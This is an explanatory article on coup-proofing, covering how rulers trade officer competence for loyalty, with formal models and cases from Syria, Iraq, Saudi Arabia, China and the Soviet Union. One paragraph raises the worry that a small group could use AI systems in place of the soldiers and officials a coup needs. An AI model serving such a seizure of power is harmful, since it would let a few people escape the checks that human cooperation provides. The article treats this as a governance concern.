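# Coup-proofing: choosing subordinates for loyalty and what it costs in competence

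## What is a coup, and how do rulers guard against one?

Coup-proofing is what a regime does to prevent a military coup. Rulers who fear their own soldiers give important commands to relatives or members of their own sect, keep a second armed force near the capital, move generals from post to post and sometimes purge them. Many of these measures make an army worse at fighting foreign enemies. In the loyalty–competence trade-off, as it is usually called, a leader must accept less able subordinates to get more loyal ones, and vice versa. Scholars disagree about how steep the trade-off is and whether every ruler faces it.

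### Coups, assassinations and revolts

Much of the vocabulary comes from James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, three regimes that had proved surprisingly hard to overthrow. His account of the coup itself comes from Edward Luttwak, who wrote a handbook on how to stage one. In Luttwak's account, plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. They must seize power quickly and then quickly win acceptance from the remaining officials and the public. They need a few units in the right places and everyone else to go along, so they never have to defeat the whole army.

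Quinlivan calls a coup much more ambitious than an assassination because the plotters want to govern afterwards, while an assassin may only want the leader dead. The people behind a coup start at the centre of power, whereas a revolt spreads through the population or the ranks and has to work its way there.

After a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991, many people predicted that officers would depose Saddam Hussein within months. Instead, he faced a revolt. Defeated army units rebelled near Basra, in the south, and the largely Shiite population joined them. The revolt spread up the highways to Karbala, just south of Baghdad, in six days. Baghdad stayed quiet, with loyal troops and police visibly at their posts. Soldiers started the revolt, but it was not a coup, because they were not a small group trying to take over the state from inside.

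To count coups, Powell and Thyne (2011) limit the plotters to elites within the state apparatus, military or civilian, and require that they target the chief executive. They therefore exclude a mutiny in which nobody directly challenged Nepal's Prime Minister Koirala, and the events of 1959 in Argentina, where military pressure forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign but Frondizi stayed in office. In their dataset, which they still update, an attempt counts as a success if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days.

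### Why rulers worry

Quinlivan counts fifty-five attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, about half of them successful. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949. Coups were common in dictatorships generally, and accounted for more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader in them between 1945 and 2002, according to earlier figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015).

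allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) lists military takeovers since 2020 in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon, and two in Burkina Faso. Rulers who themselves took power by force are also at risk. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niamey, the capital of Niger, fought for several hours against troops loyal to the junta that had seized power in 2023, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

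The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, points out that insurgencies, street protests and even most foreign wars leave a government some time to notice and correct its mistakes, while a ruler who underestimates a coup plot rarely gets a second chance. She therefore expects regimes with weak institutions and a history of trouble with their officers to guard against those officers first, even with a strong enemy at the border. She presents this as a strong tendency, though a ruler's personality or misjudgment can lead to exceptions.

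Some rulers brought the danger of a coup under control. Hafez al-Asad took over Syria in a bloodless coup in 1970, Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979, and both were still in office when Quinlivan wrote twenty years later, despite military defeats. He attributes much of their survival to coup-proofing. But he also reports other explanations for the decline of coups in Arab countries: military governments had failed to solve their countries' problems, officers had lost prestige by losing wars, and civilian technocrats had become more important. Quinlivan does not compare his three surviving regimes with any that took the same precautions and fell anyway, so they cannot show how much each factor mattered.

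### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs armed men to fight foreign armies or rebels at home, but a force strong enough to protect the government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Scholars call this the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev quote Machiavelli's version about mercenary captains, in which an able captain cannot be trusted because he will pursue his own greatness, and a poor one will ruin his employer by losing. Taken at face value, the dilemma means a ruler must either build an army and risk a coup or go without one and stay exposed to other enemies. Costa Rica, Samoa and Kiribati keep no army, but few governments have neighbours that allow it. Coup-proofing is an attempt to build an army that can fight abroad but cannot overthrow the ruler.

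McMahon and Slantchev think the classic dilemma is badly framed. Officers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies, so a grave foreign threat can make them more loyal. Their formal model also gives reason to doubt that rulers gain by hiring incompetent officers. Soldiers can also betray a ruler by declining to stop a popular uprising, which is the starting point of *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022). A ruler therefore wants officers who will never attack him and who will fight for him against an uprising. Measures that secure the first, such as keeping tanks far from the capital, do nothing to secure the second and may well hinder it.

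### Quinlivan's five elements

Quinlivan found five common elements in the way Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves:

- The ruler fills the posts that matter most in a coup from a community of trust (a family, tribe, sect or party circle) and accepts looser standards of loyalty elsewhere.
- A parallel force, outside the regular army's chain of command but with comparable weapons, sits close enough to the centres of power to fight any unit that turns on them.
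- Several security agencies with overlapping duties watch the army and one another, and each has its own line to the leadership.
- The regime encourages "expertness", meaning technical military skill, among the regular officers.
- Money pays for all of it, from oil in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, and in Syria partly from other Arab states' subsidies and from control over import licences.

Quinlivan's arithmetic shows why special loyalties are not enough by themselves. The Alawites, the religious minority to which Asad belonged, make up 12 percent of Syrians, and men aged 20 to 39 are 11.4 percent of the population. If every Alawite man of that age joined the security forces, they would supply 13.7 men per 1,000 inhabitants. American police number slightly more than 2 per 1,000, but a state that must hold order by force may need as many as 20, as in Northern Ireland. Saddam Hussein's tribe was much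 smaller, at about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population. To supply the 10,000 or so lower-ranking soldiers of a single division, a community needs more than 70,000 members and has to send every man in the age group. Trusted people can hold the key commands and staff a guard, but a large field army has to come from everybody else, so the dilemma remains.

Rulers need more than one security agency for a similar reason. In 1973 Iraq had a single security chief, Nazim Kzar, and he nearly succeeded in a coup. Iraq created more security agencies after that.

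### Do rulers want skilled officers?

Coup-proofing can rely on skilled officers as well as loyal incompetents, because, Quinlivan argues, skill makes officers cautious. An officer who understands what an operation requires will assume that he may have to fight the parallel force and conclude that he needs several times its strength. He then has to bring more units into the plot, which means more conspirators and more messages between them, with each message giving the security agencies another chance to catch him. Professionals also depend on detailed plans, which take time and coordination and give the agencies more to find.

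Talmadge argues nearly the reverse. In her account, regimes that fear coups suppress expertise. They not only favour loyal officers but also select against those who have proved themselves in combat. An officer who wins battles easily can also run a conspiracy, and other officers and troops are likely to follow him. Realistic exercises are also dangerous to the regime, because they teach skills useful in a coup and give officers an excuse to move units and weapons to places from which they could seize power.

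Talmadge probably has the stronger argument, at least about field commanders. Quinlivan's main evidence for expertise is that all three states built cadet academies and staff colleges, which most states have. He also mentions that the Saudi air force commonly limits fuel for training flights, which fits her account better than his. And his mechanism only works where there is a credible parallel force, because without one a skilled officer may decide that a coup is worth attempting. Still, the two may partly be describing different things, since a regime can teach its officers staff work in a classroom but forbid them to practise it with a division.

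### Four practices and three tests

Quinlivan argues that coup-proofing weakens an army above the level of the single unit. A well-paid guard brigade may fight well, but the best weapons and the reserves go to a force under a different chain of command. Before the 1973 war with Israel, for instance, Syria gave its new T-62 tanks to divisions that it held back from the opening assault. Talmadge looks for the damage more systematically, by comparing what armies do in four areas. She also describes two ideal types that no real army matches exactly.

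| Area | Practices for conventional war | Practices for preventing coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Officers rise by performance in battle or in exercises; poor ones lose their commands | Loyalty and family, sectarian or ethnic ties decide; proven ability can end a career |
| Training | Frequent, realistic exercises for small and large units | Few exercises, limits on live fire and on the number of units that may practise together, above all near the capital |
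| Command | Commanders in the field take many decisions, within one clear chain of command | Headquarters decides even tactical matters, the ruler may control key units directly, and officers rotate often |
| Information | Reports move freely up the hierarchy and between units | Units have little contact with one another, agents watch the officers, and subordinates keep bad news to themselves |

North Vietnam, Israel and the United States come close to the middle column. Her examples of the other type are Iraq for much of Saddam Hussein's rule, Argentina under its military government of 1976 to 1983, and the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941.

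In her doctoral dissertation, *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, Talmadge (2011) judges the results by three tests of what she calls battlefield effectiveness. Cohesion is whether units stand and fight under fire or desert and surrender. Basic tactics includes handling weapons properly, using terrain for cover and retreating in good order. Complex operations require different arms, such as infantry, tanks and artillery, to work together while junior commanders improvise within a larger plan. An army that passes all three tests is excellent, and one that fails only at complex operations is adequate. A mediocre army holds together without tactical skill, often because its soldiers expect punishment if they run, while a poor one falls apart when it meets the enemy.

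Fighting well is not the same as winning. The German army fought very well in both world wars and lost them, and the Soviet army fought badly against Finland in 1939–40 and won. Wealth, population, terrain, allies and war aims also affect who prevails, so the outcome of a war doesn't prove whether coup-proofing harmed an army. Casualty counts don't help much either, since an army can have low losses because it is skilled or because it gave up at once. The ratings are limited because they rest on a scholar's reading of particular battles and cover only conventional war between states. The US Army in Vietnam mostly passed the three tests, yet its operations did little to undermine an enemy that avoided conventional battle. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) applies the scheme to North and South Vietnam and to Iran and Iraq.

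### Loyal to whom?

So far this section has used "loyalty" to mean whatever keeps an officer out of a plot, but officers can be loyal to different things. Personal loyalty is commitment to a particular leader, whatever that leader decides. Group loyalty is commitment to a family, tribe, sect or party circle. Institutional loyalty is commitment to an army, a ruling party, a constitution or the state, whoever is in charge. The three are easy to confuse when they lead an officer to act the same way.

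Loyalties to family, commander and religious community can conflict in a crisis. In 1984 Asad's brother Rifaat, who commanded the largest parallel force in Damascus, confronted him for weeks in a struggle over the succession. Kinship had not kept Rifaat loyal, and the sheikhs of one Alawite community reportedly ordered their followers to quit his units. Saudi Arabia has a similar but calmer mixture of loyalties. Quinlivan describes the tribes' bond with the royal family as personal loyalty, and says that only nontribal Saudis relate to their rulers through an "abstract notion of citizenship".

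Institutional loyalty matters most for the trade-off between loyalty and competence. In a personalist dictatorship, where one person controls appointments and policy, Talmadge notes that a rival can take power by arresting or killing that person and perhaps a small circle. Able officers are therefore a constant danger. She argues that strong single-party states have much less to fear from coups and so can promote on merit. An officer who serves the party or the state can be both capable and safe for that institution, but this does little to reassure a leader who means to break its rules. That may be why, as Quinlivan observes, rulers who fear coups try to break down the army's loyalty to itself as a body even when they are willing to improve its technical skill.

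People who study AI governance now ask the same question about companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. They ask because a few leaders there choose the staff who would be among the first able to object if someone misused those models. Some also worry that a small group could one day use AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every coup has needed.

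## Why would a ruler prefer a less able subordinate?

Talmadge worries that able officers could run a conspiracy themselves. Formal models of dictatorship include a less obvious danger, in which a subordinate learns of someone else's plot, sees that it will probably succeed, and accepts money to keep quiet. An able subordinate is more dangerous in this case because he can better judge which side will win.

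*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this idea as a game between a ruler, his adviser (the "vizier") and an enemy. The adviser stays loyal when he gains more from loyalty than from betrayal, not because of his character, and the ruler knows this when he hires him. In a later Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, Sonin called the game a "toy model", useful for seeing roughly how something works but not for precise forecasts.

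### The adviser's price

The ruler hires an adviser of competence θ, a number from 0 to 1, and promises him a wage w. An enemy then appears, strong with probability q and otherwise weak. A strong enemy will overthrow the ruler unless the ruler takes costly precautions, while a weak one will fail in any case. Only the adviser receives a signal of the enemy's strength, and greater competence only reduces his false alarms. If the enemy is strong, he always receives a warning. If the enemy is weak, he recognises this with probability θ and receives a false alarm with probability 1 − θ.

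An adviser who has a warning about an enemy can pass it on, and the ruler then takes precautions, survives and pays him an amount w. The adviser can instead accept a bribe B from the enemy and say nothing. He then collects B if the enemy is strong and the ruler falls, but gets nothing if the warning was wrong and the ruler survives.

With a wage of w = 1 and a share q = 0.25 of enemies who are strong, 1,000 enemies include 250 strong and 750 weak ones. An adviser with competence θ = 0.5 receives a warning about all the strong enemies and half the weak ones, or 625 warnings. Only 40 percent of these are real, so a bribe pays out 40 percent of the time, and he will refuse anything below 2.5. An adviser with θ = 0 receives a warning about every enemy. One in four is real, so his price is 4. At θ = 1 every warning is real, and the adviser will betray the ruler for anything above 1, his wage.

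In general, the chance that the enemy is strong once the adviser has a warning is q/[q + (1 − q)(1 − θ)]. He stays loyal if B multiplied by that chance is no more than w, which rearranges to

B ≤ w[1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q)/q]

The second term in the brackets is the extra payment the adviser demands for the risk of backing a losing plot. It shrinks to zero as θ approaches 1. An able adviser knows when a plot will win, so he accepts a smaller payment to betray the ruler.

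The ruler can raise the wage w, and doubling it doubles the bribe needed to turn any adviser. But to keep the best-informed adviser loyal, he has to pay a wage that matches the enemy's bribe, while he can keep a poorly informed one for a fraction of that amount.

Without false alarms, this logic would lead a ruler to hire the worst adviser he can find. In the example, a ruler whose adviser has θ = 0 takes precautions 1,000 times to stop 250 dangerous enemies, while a ruler with a perfect and loyal adviser takes them 250 times. Egorov and Sonin therefore predict that competence rises with the cost of precautions. They also predict that it falls as rivals grow richer or stronger. A richer rival can more easily meet the adviser's price. When a larger share of enemies is strong (a higher q), more warnings are genuine, which makes betrayal safer. If half of all enemies are strong, the adviser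 with θ = 0.5 can be bribed for 1.5 instead of 2.5.

These predictions give only the direction of each effect. The 2011 paper also has a closed formula for the ruler's best choice of θ, but it is a poor basis for numerical examples. Under the paper's assumption that the value of holding power to the ruler (Y) is less than the largest bribe the enemy might offer (A), the wage appears to be negative whenever θ is above zero.

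Sonin writes in his column that in the last months of the Second World War, Hitler replaced professional military leaders with colleagues from the early Nazi Party. Russian ministers have more responsibility than Duma deputies, so they cannot be as incompetent, and Sonin thinks this explains why several ministers criticised a law in public while the deputies stayed silent. He chose these examples because they fit his argument, so they don't test it. Hitler's case suits Talmadge's account at least as well, since his own officers had tried to kill him in July 1944.

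### Why punishment helps so little

A ruler can threaten traitors with something worse than losing their wages, but he can punish them only if he survives. The threat therefore does not deter an adviser who is sure that the plot will succeed.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, include punishment explicitly. They also let the adviser err in both directions, so that he can miss a real danger as well as imagine one, and θ now runs from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1. If he betrays a ruler who survives, he loses his wage and suffers a punishment π. His price becomes

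w + (w + π)(1 − θ)(1 − q)/(qθ)

With w = 1 and q = 0.25 as before, this gives the following prices.

| Chance that the adviser reads the danger correctly (θ) | Price if a failed traitor only loses his wage | Price if he also suffers a punishment worth ten wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 34 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 1.33 | 4.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Punishment works on advisers who have doubts, and best on those who are guessing, but it has no effect on an adviser who is certain. The threat of punishment also widens the gap between dull and able advisers from 4 to 1 to 34 to 1, so a ruler who relies on terror has, if anything, more reason to choose mediocre ones.

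Egorov and Sonin's 2026 model is dynamic, which lets them examine how a regime changes with age. A ruler can fall because an able adviser betrays him or because a loyal one misses the danger, and the more he has to lose, the more he prefers the loyal one. Repression gives him more to lose. A ruler who executes his opponents faces fewer challengers for a while, but if he falls, his successor has more reason to execute him, because a deposed ruler with a record of killing opponents is dangerous to leave alive. He responds by hiring advisers who know less and give worse advice.

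On this account, a new leader may start out with brilliant people and replace them as he becomes afraid. Egorov and Sonin concede that some autocrats appoint able reformers late in their rule. They cite Franco, whose technocrats reformed the Spanish economy in 1957–59, and note that repression had dropped sharply beforehand. That is consistent with the theory, but one favourable case is a weak test. They also say that their theory is not about war, despite the title. The adviser in their model deliberately hides a danger he has seen, whereas the "yes men" in an earlier model by the economist Canice Prendergast have an incentive to agree with the boss.

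### What an able subordinate can do without the ruler

A subordinate who expects a tolerable future after the ruler has gone can be disloyal without knowing anything about plots. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be, which determines the ruler's chance of survival, and who also does another job, such as running the economy, at which he may be competent or incompetent. A later ruler may hire him if he is out of work. Competent subordinates have less to lose from a change of ruler, so they do less to defend the present one.

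In Egorov and Sonin's model, an adviser is dangerous only when he learns of a real plot against the ruler. In Zakharov's, a skilled official such as a finance minister is always a little less committed, because his skills would be just as useful to the next ruler. Zakharov's account seems closer to how most officials behave, since all of them can imagine working for someone else and few ever hear of a coup plot.

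Zakharov predicts that rulers who care about economic performance will hire abler people and have shorter tenures, while rulers who care more about the distant future will hire incompetent people more often. Long-lived regimes should therefore not perform better economically, even though their leaders have had longer to learn. Egorov and Sonin's 2026 model also implies that old dictators will have mediocre staff, but in their model the same ruler's staff gets worse over time. Zakharov's mechanism can produce this pattern even if no ruler's staff gets worse, because rulers who hired able people have already fallen. Comparing old regimes with young ones cannot distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would have to follow individual rulers and see whether their appointments get worse.

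An able subordinate may also leave. In *La Cordata*, Dessein and Garicano (2025) study election campaigns, where the winning team takes everything. When the polls turn bad, followers with good careers elsewhere quit, while those with nowhere else to go stay. Bruno Le Maire, for instance, resigned as foreign affairs adviser to the French presidential candidate François Fillon in 2017, when Fillon said he would carry on despite a criminal investigation. Le Maire later became finance minister under the winner, Emmanuel Macron.

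Money does not remove the problem in their model. A leader can keep a talented follower through bad news by paying him more than he could earn elsewhere, but a less able loyalist may be cheaper. They think start-ups that pay in shares face a similar problem, because talented employees leave when the shares look likely to be worthless.

In the 2011 vizier model, a ruler who is weak compared with his enemy hires less able people. Dessein and Garicano instead expect leaders to choose loyalists when the two sides are evenly matched. When one side is far ahead, its followers have little reason to quit, so its leader can hire for talent. A leader who is far behind also hires for talent, because he will lose anyway if the news is bad and wants the best team in case it is good.

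Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) point out in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* that a dictator may treat a deputy's resignation as a betrayal and punish it with prison or death. They argue that in many cases the deputy's only real alternative to serving is to seize power himself.

### Deputies who want the throne

In a summary for *Models of Autocracy* (2026), a conference session of the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics, Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja describe a model in which an able agent brings in more revenue for the ruler but is also more likely to succeed if he tries to seize power. He also has more reason to try, because the skills that help him seize power will help him keep it, whereas a mediocre plotter must expect his own deputy to overthrow him soon.

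In this model a ruler may prefer to have no deputy at all, an option that the 2011 model leaves out. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* calls this the Idi Amin Principle, after the Ugandan dictator, who had no regular right-hand man in eight years and often served as his own defence minister. A ruler is most likely to go without a deputy when he is too incompetent to be confident of winning a fight for power, or when holding power is so lucrative that any deputy would be tempted to seize it.

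Rulers who take a deputy choose someone neither too able nor too incompetent. Gehlbach's example is Vyacheslav Molotov under Stalin, who was capable but less able than Trotsky. More competent rulers will accept more competent deputies. Kemal Atatürk, who led Turkey for fifteen years, relied for most of that time on İsmet İnönü, a gifted diplomat and strategist who eventually succeeded him. Gehlbach regards such partnerships as exceptional because they require an able ruler and luck in finding the right deputy.

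Each of these types is based on one well-known regime, so the cases illustrate the argument but do not test it. The link between a ruler's ability and his deputy's is still an important addition, because it explains why two dictators facing the same enemies might staff their governments very differently. It also suggests that the trade-off between loyalty and competence is most severe under the least able rulers.

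A deputy who is harmless when appointed may become dangerous later. *The Dictator's Inner Circle* models subordinates whose capacity to stage a coup grows with time in office, and applies the model to cabinet ministers in postcolonial Sub-Saharan Africa. A minister's risk of dismissal rises at first, then drops once he is entrenched.

### When a dangerous enemy makes generals loyal

An adviser who takes a bribe from the enemy leaves the enemy in power, whereas a general who seizes power must then face the same enemy. McMahon and Slantchev base their objection to the trade-off between loyalty and competence on this difference, and the numbers behind their graphs illustrate how it works.

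Being ruler is worth 1 and being a general 0.25. Attempting a coup reduces the general's payoff by 0.3 even if he wins. He is able enough to turn each unit of resources into 16 units of army strength, so a quarter of a unit gives him an army of strength 4. The ruler's own defences have strength 1. The probability that a coup succeeds is the general's share of their combined strength, 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

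Suppose the outside enemy also has strength 4. The army has an even chance of beating it, whoever is in charge. A loyal general can expect 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If he tries a coup, he must win twice, and can expect 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.1. He stays loyal. Now shrink the enemy to strength 1, which the army beats 80 percent of the time. Loyalty is worth 0.2 and a coup 0.34, so he attacks the ruler. In general the army stays loyal only if the threat is at least

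T* = (θm/c)[θm/(θm + 1) − (b + c)]

where m is the general's resources, c the cost of a coup and b the value of his present position.

A ruler who knows that the enemy is weak can still avoid a coup by giving the general a smaller army. Against an enemy of strength 1, the ruler would ideally want an army of strength 3, which wins 75 percent of the time. To keep the general loyal, he must limit the army to about 2.2, which lowers his chance of winning to 69 percent. Alternatively, he can appoint a general from a more privileged group. A general who values his position at 0.45 instead of 0.25 stays loyal even with the full army. A community of trust is therefore useful to the ruler apart from any affection or kinship, because its members already benefit from the regime and he can safely give them larger armies.

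McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler should always hire the most able general he can find. In their model, the war and the coup depend only on the general's ability multiplied by his resources, θm. A general with twice the ability and half the budget is just as useful and just as dangerous, and he costs half as much. Hiring incompetent officers therefore wastes money, because the ruler could be equally safe by giving able officers smaller budgets.

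Coups happen in this model only when the general knows how serious the threat is and the ruler doesn't. If the ruler equips the army for an enemy of strength 4 but the enemy has strength 1, the general turns on him. If the ruler underestimates the enemy instead, the army stays loyal, but its chance of victory falls from 50 percent to about 35 percent.

They also criticise the 2011 vizier model directly. Competence in that model, they argue, has nothing to do with the ability to defeat the enemy, and a ruler who expected a foolish vizier to lose wars would be less keen to save money by hiring one. This criticism is fair for a field commander but weaker for a security chief, whom the ruler values for what he knows. A ruler can take away half of a general's tanks, but he cannot expect to halve a security chief's knowledge of plots by cutting his budget. The two models disagree partly because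 they describe different jobs.

If Saddam Hussein tolerated able commanders only while he needed them against Iran, he should have removed them when the war ended in 1988. To test this, McMahon and Slantchev traced the 27 men other than Saddam who served in the Iraqi high command in 1987 or 1988. By 1990 or 1991, eleven held the same post, eight had been promoted, two had retired, and two had died, one in combat and one in an accident. They could not trace the other four. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 76 percent of those still alive. This counts against the idea that he removed able commanders as soon as it was safe. But it covers only the most senior men over a couple of years, and it is little evidence of whether Saddam passed over lower-ranking officers for being too good.

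McMahon and Slantchev also cite studies that find fewer coups in countries at war or in an international crisis, as one would expect if soldiers and rulers agree about the danger at such times. But armies at the front also have fewer opportunities to seize the capital, and crises can rally people behind a leader, so other explanations fit the pattern too. Some of McMahon and Slantchev's own examples suggest that a grave threat does not always hold officers back. In March 2012, Malian soldiers overthrew President Touré in the middle of a Tuareg rebellion that they then had to face themselves, and Syria's many coups came while Israel remained a serious enemy. McMahon and Slantchev can answer that officers and rulers disagreed about how grave the threat was, but this is hard to check because such disagreement is hard to measure.

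### Armies that stand aside

The argument that threats produce loyalty assumes that the army must fight the outside enemy no matter who rules. Jack Paine drops this assumption in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, where officers can also stand aside and let an uprising succeed. Able, professional armies have less to lose by doing this because they often survive a change of regime intact, while a personal guard recruited for its ties to the ruler usually cannot expect to survive one.

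Paine's *Supporting Information for "Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma"* gives conditions under which an army will defend its ruler. In an invented example that ignores coups, an able army has an even chance of saving the ruler. It expects a position worth 0.4 under the new government if it stands aside, and half as much if it fights and loses. It will then fight only if its present position is worth at least 0.6. If the rebels are equally strong but are revolutionaries who would leave the officers with only 0.1 after standing aside, and again half as much after fighting and losing, the army will fight for a position worth only 0.15.

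In 2011, Egypt's army declined to crush the protests, President Mubarak resigned, and the generals took over the government. In Syria the same year, Alawite-led units had reason to fear what a new regime would do to them, and they fought for Bashar al-Asad.

Paine finds that a ruler picks a competent army only when the outside threat is strong and its victory would be disastrous for the officers. If the officers could tolerate the new regime, the ruler prefers a personalist army however strong the opposition gets. *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, an earlier version of the argument, distinguishes revolutionary from non-revolutionary opponents and goes further, finding no trade-off against the non-revolutionary ones. The personalist army may be less skilled, but it fights so much harder to keep the ruler in power that it also protects him better.

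In Paine's model, counting coups can understate the danger a ruler faces from able officers. Over one range of the army's prospects after a transition, the probability of a coup falls to zero because the army would rather let the ruler fall than replace him. The army still endangers the ruler, but this danger would not appear in a dataset of coup attempts.

The models differ on what a ruler should do when his enemies grow stronger. In the 2011 vizier model, he hires less able people. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, he keeps hiring the ablest. In Paine's, the choice depends on who the enemies are. A dictator has no reason to improve his army if he faces protesters who would leave the generals in their posts, but he may have to if he faces guerrillas who would shoot the generals.

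## How do rulers choose, move and remove commanders for loyalty?

Real rulers have to guess who is loyal, whereas the ruler in Paine's model knows which army is loyal and can choose it. An officer who is plotting usually behaves like a loyal one until the coup, so rulers judge officers by visible signs such as family, sect, party record and friends. Because they sometimes guess wrong, rulers also move commanders before those commanders can build a following, assign political officers to watch them, and dismiss any who start to look dangerous.

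### Communities of trust

Syria's rulers arrived at an Alawite high command largely by removing officers from other groups. Quinlivan traces the process back to the French colonial administration, which recruited officers mostly from minorities (Alawites, Druze, Isma'ilis, Christians and Kurds) and few from the Sunni majority. For twenty years after independence these groups plotted with and against one another, and the winners sometimes removed almost all of the losing group's officers. Kurdish officers lost their places after a coup in 1954, Sunni officers after the Baath Party's coup in 1963, and Druze officers a few years later, after their own coup attempt failed. By 1970 Alawites held virtually all the main positions. A party document described the recruits of the 1960s as men recommended for "friendship, family relationship, and sometimes mere personal acquaintance". Sharing a sect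 did not guarantee loyalty, though. In 1970 Asad overthrew Salah al-Jadid, a fellow Alawite general with whom he had taken power four years earlier.

The Saudi community of trust grew from one family. Ibn Saud, the founder of the kingdom, began his conquest of Arabia with about sixty men. He then bound other tribes to him by marriage, sometimes to the bereaved relatives of enemies he had defeated, which also let him watch them. In 1929 he had to fight the Ikhwan, Bedouin warriors who had helped him conquer the country and wanted to keep raiding across the new borders. The tribes that stayed loyal to him during their revolt still supply the National Guard, which protects the regime. The regular army recruits heavily from the Hejaz, the western region he conquered.

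Quinlivan calculated that there were 13.7 Alawite men aged 20 to 39 for every 1,000 Syrians. The table applies the same calculation to other communities, using his population shares and his figures for the proportion of men of that age in each country.

| Community | Share of the population | Men aged 20–39 per 1,000 inhabitants, if all of them serve |
|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein's tribe (Iraq) | 0.1% | 0.1 |
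| Al-Saud family (Saudi Arabia) | 0.2% | 0.3 |
| Alawites (Syria) | 12% | 13.7 |
| Sunni Arabs (Iraq) | 20% | 27.8 |

Only Iraq's Sunni Arabs could supply on their own the 20 men per 1,000 inhabitants that a repressive state may need, and doing so would take nearly three-quarters of their young men. The figure for Syria's Alawites would rise to 18.4 if men in their forties were included, but fall to 4.6 if only one in three men aged 20 to 39 served.

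A field army makes the shortage worse. In the late 1990s Syria had nine regular army divisions and two guards and special forces divisions. If each division had 10,000 lower-ranking soldiers, a community with Syria's age structure would need about 175,000 members to fill the guards and special forces divisions, even if every young man joined, and nearly a million to fill all eleven. Syria's rulers could therefore be selective only about certain posts. A colonel with tanks an hour from the palace matters more in a coup than a general on a distant frontier, so rulers look more closely at the colonel's family background.

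### Rotation

A commander who wants to lead his men against the government has to know which of them would follow him. He learns this by working with them for a long time, and rotation shortens that time. In December 1973 Mao Zedong ordered eight of China's eleven regional commanders to exchange posts. Xu Shiyou had run the Nanjing region since the mid-1950s, and Chen Xilian and Han Xianchu had each held a region for more than a decade. The commanders moved largely without their staffs, so each arrived in a region where the officers owed their careers to someone else.

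The same separation harms an army in war. A new commander doesn't know the terrain or which of his subordinates exaggerate, and his staff have to learn how he works. Most professional armies also move officers every two or three years to broaden their experience, so frequent moves alone are weak evidence that a ruler fears a coup. Stronger evidence is that he moves popular commanders, or shifts those whose loyalty he doubts to posts with little power. Saddam Hussein moved doubtful commanders to such posts, using party files that recorded each member's tribal ties.

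Rotation can also spread a network instead of breaking it up. He Weidong led China's Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, from 2019 to 2022. *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals*, by the political scientist Joel Wuthnow, lists seven of his subordinates who later fell with him. Four had held their posts there for only a year or two. By 2025 the seven held senior posts in the navy, the armed police, the national operations centre, and the southern and eastern commands. Wuthnow suggests that He Weidong may have kept them together as a clique, with help from the general who oversaw promotions. If so, short tenures had greatly extended the clique's reach. But most of these moves were promotions, and the men may simply have been able officers who knew one another.

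### Divided command and political officers

A ruler can also prevent any one general from commanding enough of the army to act alone. He keeps some units under a separate chain of command that reports directly to him, as with the rival guard forces, and stations the rest far away. After a survey in 1974, the Saudis moved the regular army to new military cities near the borders. The bases guard the likely invasion routes, but they also keep the army's tanks far from the royal family.

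Limits on training and communication work in the same way. If every exercise needs approval from headquarters, a tank column that moves without it is already a warning. If brigades may not contact their neighbours directly, a plotter has to use channels that the security agencies watch. In a war, however, a brigade commander who needs help from the next unit must ask through headquarters, and the enemy may have moved by the time the answer arrives. In Talmadge's terms, these restrictions damage complex operations most.

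Communist armies added the political officer, or commissar. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) explains that commissars in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) work beside operational commanders, typically at the same grade and rank, to ensure that the commanders follow the party's ideology and directives. The commissar has his own career ladder, so he gains little by covering for the commander, and anyone plotting a coup must win him over or get around him.

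Broadly, Stalin gave commissars an equal say with commanders when he doubted that his officers would hold firm, and gave commanders sole authority when he needed them to fight better. He restored the commissars' equal say in May 1937, as he began arresting his generals, and withdrew it in August 1940, after the Red Army's poor showing against Finland. He restored it in July 1941, weeks after Germany invaded and whole armies began to surrender, and withdrew it again in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad.

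Commissars can also side with the officers they watch. Three of the seven subordinates on Wuthnow's list were commissars, and Miao Hua, who headed the PLA's political branch, was removed in the same purge. But the commissar who served beside He Weidong in the Eastern Theatre escaped the purge, which Wuthnow counts as evidence against an organised clique.

### Purges under Stalin and Mobutu

A purge removes suspects altogether and frightens the officers who stay. But an officer who expects to be arrested has a reason to strike first, which may be why the largest purges come from rulers who are already firmly in control.

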